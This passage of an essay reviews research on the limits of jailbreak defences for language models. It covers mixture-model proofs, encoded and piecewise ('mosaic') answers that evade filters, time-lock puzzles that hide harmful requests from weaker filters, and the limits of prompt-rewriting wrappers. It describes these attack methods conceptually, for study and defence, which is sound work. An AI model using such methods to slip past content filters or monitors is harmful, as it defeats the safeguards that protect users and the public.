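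The problem is harder to solve because adversarial training needs a good search for attacks. Automatic search finds stronger attacks on image models than people do, but people still find the strongest attacks on language models, often by using personas, social pressure or several turns of conversation. A developer therefore cannot automatically generate the most important attacks during training.

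Evaluation has problems besides the errors of judge models. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same jailbreaks. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues conclude that no current kind of defence provides security that can be quantified in a well-defined way. This is a little too strong, because erase-and-check has a precise guarantee against short suffixes. But it is accurate for fluent jailbreaks, against which no defence in the table has a useful guarantee.

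### Four more optimistic views

Rando and colleagues also discuss four objections to their position.

**Bounded problems were always a simplification.** No real attacker had to limit changes to 8/255 per colour value. To fool an image classifier, an attacker could rotate the picture or take a new one. Researchers studied small changes because resisting them was necessary for real security and difficult enough to be interesting. Rando, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, an earlier version of the paper, that most image research stayed with this narrow problem even though some researchers had studied unrestricted attacks. On this view, jailbreak research looks less successful than image research because it is attempting the real problem.

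This is a good reason not to treat image classifiers as a solved case that language models fail to match, but it provides no guarantee for language. Rando and colleagues recommend studying smaller, well-defined problems for scientific purposes, since a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving the general one. Erase-and-check is useful work on one such problem, as long as nobody mistakes it for protection against all jailbreaks.

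**Preventing a harmful output may be easier than preserving a correct label.** Each of an image classifier's labels is right for some inputs and wrong for others. "Guacamole" is right for a picture of guacamole but wrong for a picture of a cat. A chat model, by contrast, should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt. A filter can therefore work on the reply alone, without the story around the request, and a refusal is always a safe alternative.

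Rando and colleagues respond that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also compare recent methods that detect harmful behaviour from a model's activations with earlier detectors for altered images, which later attacks defeated. The optimistic view is strongest for narrow topics with recognisable dangerous details, and weaker for information that is harmful only in combination or when someone malicious has it, where blocking it also means refusing legitimate users.

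Layered systems may be good enough, because users need harmful replies to be rare and several imperfect safeguards can achieve this together. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, so the benefit depends on how much the layers' errors overlap.

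Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users. They worry that the systems' complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly, so weaknesses may remain unknown until someone exploits them. This is a serious objection to trusting a company's safety claims, but it does not show that the layers are ineffective. The large differences between companies in FAR.AI's tests suggest that some combinations of safeguards work much better than others.

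**Newer models are harder to attack.** Persona prompts that nearly always worked on Vicuna never worked on GPT-4o, and several open models from 2026 resisted all 100 fluent prompts in the audit. These improvements matter because most attackers have limited time and skill. However, Mu notes that more capable models do not necessarily behave more safely.

Rando and colleagues agree that average resistance may have improved, but say that worst-case robustness has barely changed and that rare successful attacks become more dangerous as models become more capable. The claim in their full title that the field "is not making any progress" is stronger than the argument in the paper, because making successful attacks harder is progress even if some attack always remains.

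### Prompts that outweigh safety training

Some researchers have tried to prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well and $\alpha$ is the initial weight of the bad component. Safety training may make $\alpha$ very small, but the proof assumes that it is not zero.

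A prompt $s$ changes the weights. If the bad component is more likely than the good one to produce that prompt, its weight rises to

$$\frac{\alpha P_-(s)}{\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)}.$$

The main assumption is that the two components remain distinguishable. On average, each sentence drawn from the bad component must increase the log-ratio $\log(P_-(s)/P_+(s))$ by more than a fixed $\beta$. The bad component must also keep behaving badly after any prompt.

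If $\alpha$ is one in 66 million and each sentence adds 5 to the log ratio, the bad component has about 5% of the weight after three sentences and about 88% after four. The change is abrupt because each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148.

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from $-1$ to $+1$, and $\gamma$ is the highest average score that the bad component can have after any prompt. They prove that some prompt brings the whole model's average below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

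$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

With the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 4.3 sentences. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences. Safer training therefore helps, but by this formula, it lengthens the prompt only slightly.

The example's numbers come from the range Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, but those estimates concern behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not weapons instructions. They also could not extract the bad component from a model, so they substituted a separate model trained to behave badly. When they prompted Llama 2 with text from that substitute, Llama 2's behaviour worsened within a few sentences, as the theory predicts.

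The theorem also covers a developer who samples $n$ replies and shows the best-behaved one, in which case the attacker's prompt needs only $(\log n)/\beta$ more sentences. It does not cover a system that can reject the prompt or replace every bad reply with a refusal. It also guarantees only the behaviour of the next sentence, while a dangerous technical answer may need many correct sentences. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on safety training alone, but it does not show how often a particular deployed system will fail.

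### Encoded answers and answers in pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, study filters designed to block text based on its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, the result in computability theory that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. A filter therefore cannot identify every malicious program without also making mistakes about others.

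The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real computers or to prompts and replies of limited length. It also concerns only filters that must be right about every program. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still useful, because it can detect many malicious programs even if it sometimes blocks harmless ones.

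Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can get a model to encode its answer and can decode the result. If the filter receives only the encoded answer, without the code, any harmless-looking text could stand for a forbidden one. A filter that must block every text with a possible harmful meaning would therefore have to block everything.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any such code correctly and that the filter does not see the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result does not apply to methods that consider prompts and replies together. Anthropic's exchange classifier works this way, but it may still miss some disguises. Difficult encodings can also make the model less accurate, which makes its answers less useful to the attacker.

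Even a perfect filter for individual replies can miss harm spread across several conversations. An attacker can get permitted pieces separately and assemble them into something forbidden, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. In principle, a model with only two permitted replies could reveal a text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 exchanges, enough that the attack might be noticed.

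An attacker who uses more substantial pieces needs fewer exchanges but has to know what to ask for and how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, and say the risks can be mitigated.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

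*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to solve.

To make one, a person chooses two large prime numbers $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and picks another number $r$. The solution is

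$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$. Anyone who doesn't know $p$ and $q$ is believed to need $t$ squarings, one after another, and extra processors do not help. The maker can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ to its remainder modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$.

In a toy example with $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, the exponent $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 60. The maker calculates $2^4=16$, while a solver has to square ten times to reach the same answer.

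In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to write an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, assuming time-lock puzzles are secure.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that every chat model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues construct a model with a special mode for finding and solving these puzzles. They concede that it may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a later study got past the filters of several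 commercial models by exploiting the same difference in computing power. The gap is therefore a practical concern, although the headline is broader than the theorem.

The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. That is a reasonable warning about small external filters, but it does not follow for every system. The theorem concerns filters without access to the model's internals, and a company that runs its own model can read the model's activations. Anthropic's linear probe does this, so it falls outside the theorem, and only tests can show how well it works.

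Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's output, even when the filter has more computing power than the model. Their proof uses a model and a measure of harm that they construct themselves. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The result is therefore more relevant to a complex business plan that subtly discriminates against some clients than to an explicit recipe for a weapon.

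### Rewriting every dangerous prompt

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider wrappers that rewrite the prompt before the model sees it. They prove that such a wrapper cannot combine these properties:

- It gives similar prompts similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

The proof assumes that prompts form a connected space, so that the risk changes smoothly along a path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. At some point on this path, the risk first reaches the permitted limit. The wrapper leaves every prompt before that point unchanged. Since its rewrites cannot jump, it must also leave the prompt at the limit unchanged, even though that prompt does not count as safe.

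Actual text has no continuous path between prompts. Bhatt and colleagues prove a separate result for a finite set of prompts: a wrapper that makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. This limitation is much milder, because a wrapper could deliberately replace every harmful prompt with the same harmless message and lose only the information the defender wanted to remove.

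The main theorem also does not cover safety training, filters on replies, or systems that reject prompts. It is a useful warning about defences that rely on smooth rewriting, but most deployed safeguards do not have to work that way.

### From "unbounded" to "indefensible"

The pessimistic argument is right that current methods provide no useful certificate covering all prompts, but this doesn't mean every system is easy to attack. A certificate would have to rule out every successful prompt, while security in practice also depends on how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to find one. A system could have a million working jailbreaks and still be hard to misuse if finding even one takes months.

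Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that most safety training makes harmful outputs less probable without making them impossible. In their experiments, the harmful-output rate fell as filters used more computation, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. These results show why it matters to distinguish a rate above zero from a high one.

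The experiments used simple filters and a keyword measure of harm, so some of the remaining harm may be measurement error. The theoretical point can also hold when the risk is very low. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives almost any text a nonzero probability, including dangerous text in reply to an innocent question. Developers need to know whether that probability is one in ten or one in a trillion, and how much an attacker can raise it.

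A low risk measured in a test is still weaker evidence than a certificate, because an attacker chooses prompts that are likely to work, learns from refusals and can share a working method. The best evidence comes from tests by skilled attackers who know the defence and have realistic time and money. This evidence becomes outdated as attack methods improve, so developers have to repeat the tests and respond when someone finds a new jailbreak.

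A developer who needs a stronger guarantee can restrict the language the system accepts. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system limited to approved prompt templates and replies. With 100 templates and 50 possible entries for each, a developer could check all 5,000 prompts individually, but would have to check about 12.5 million pairs to rule out harmful combinations of two different prompts. Such restrictions might be practical for a booking service, but users would lose the open-ended conversation that makes a chat model useful.
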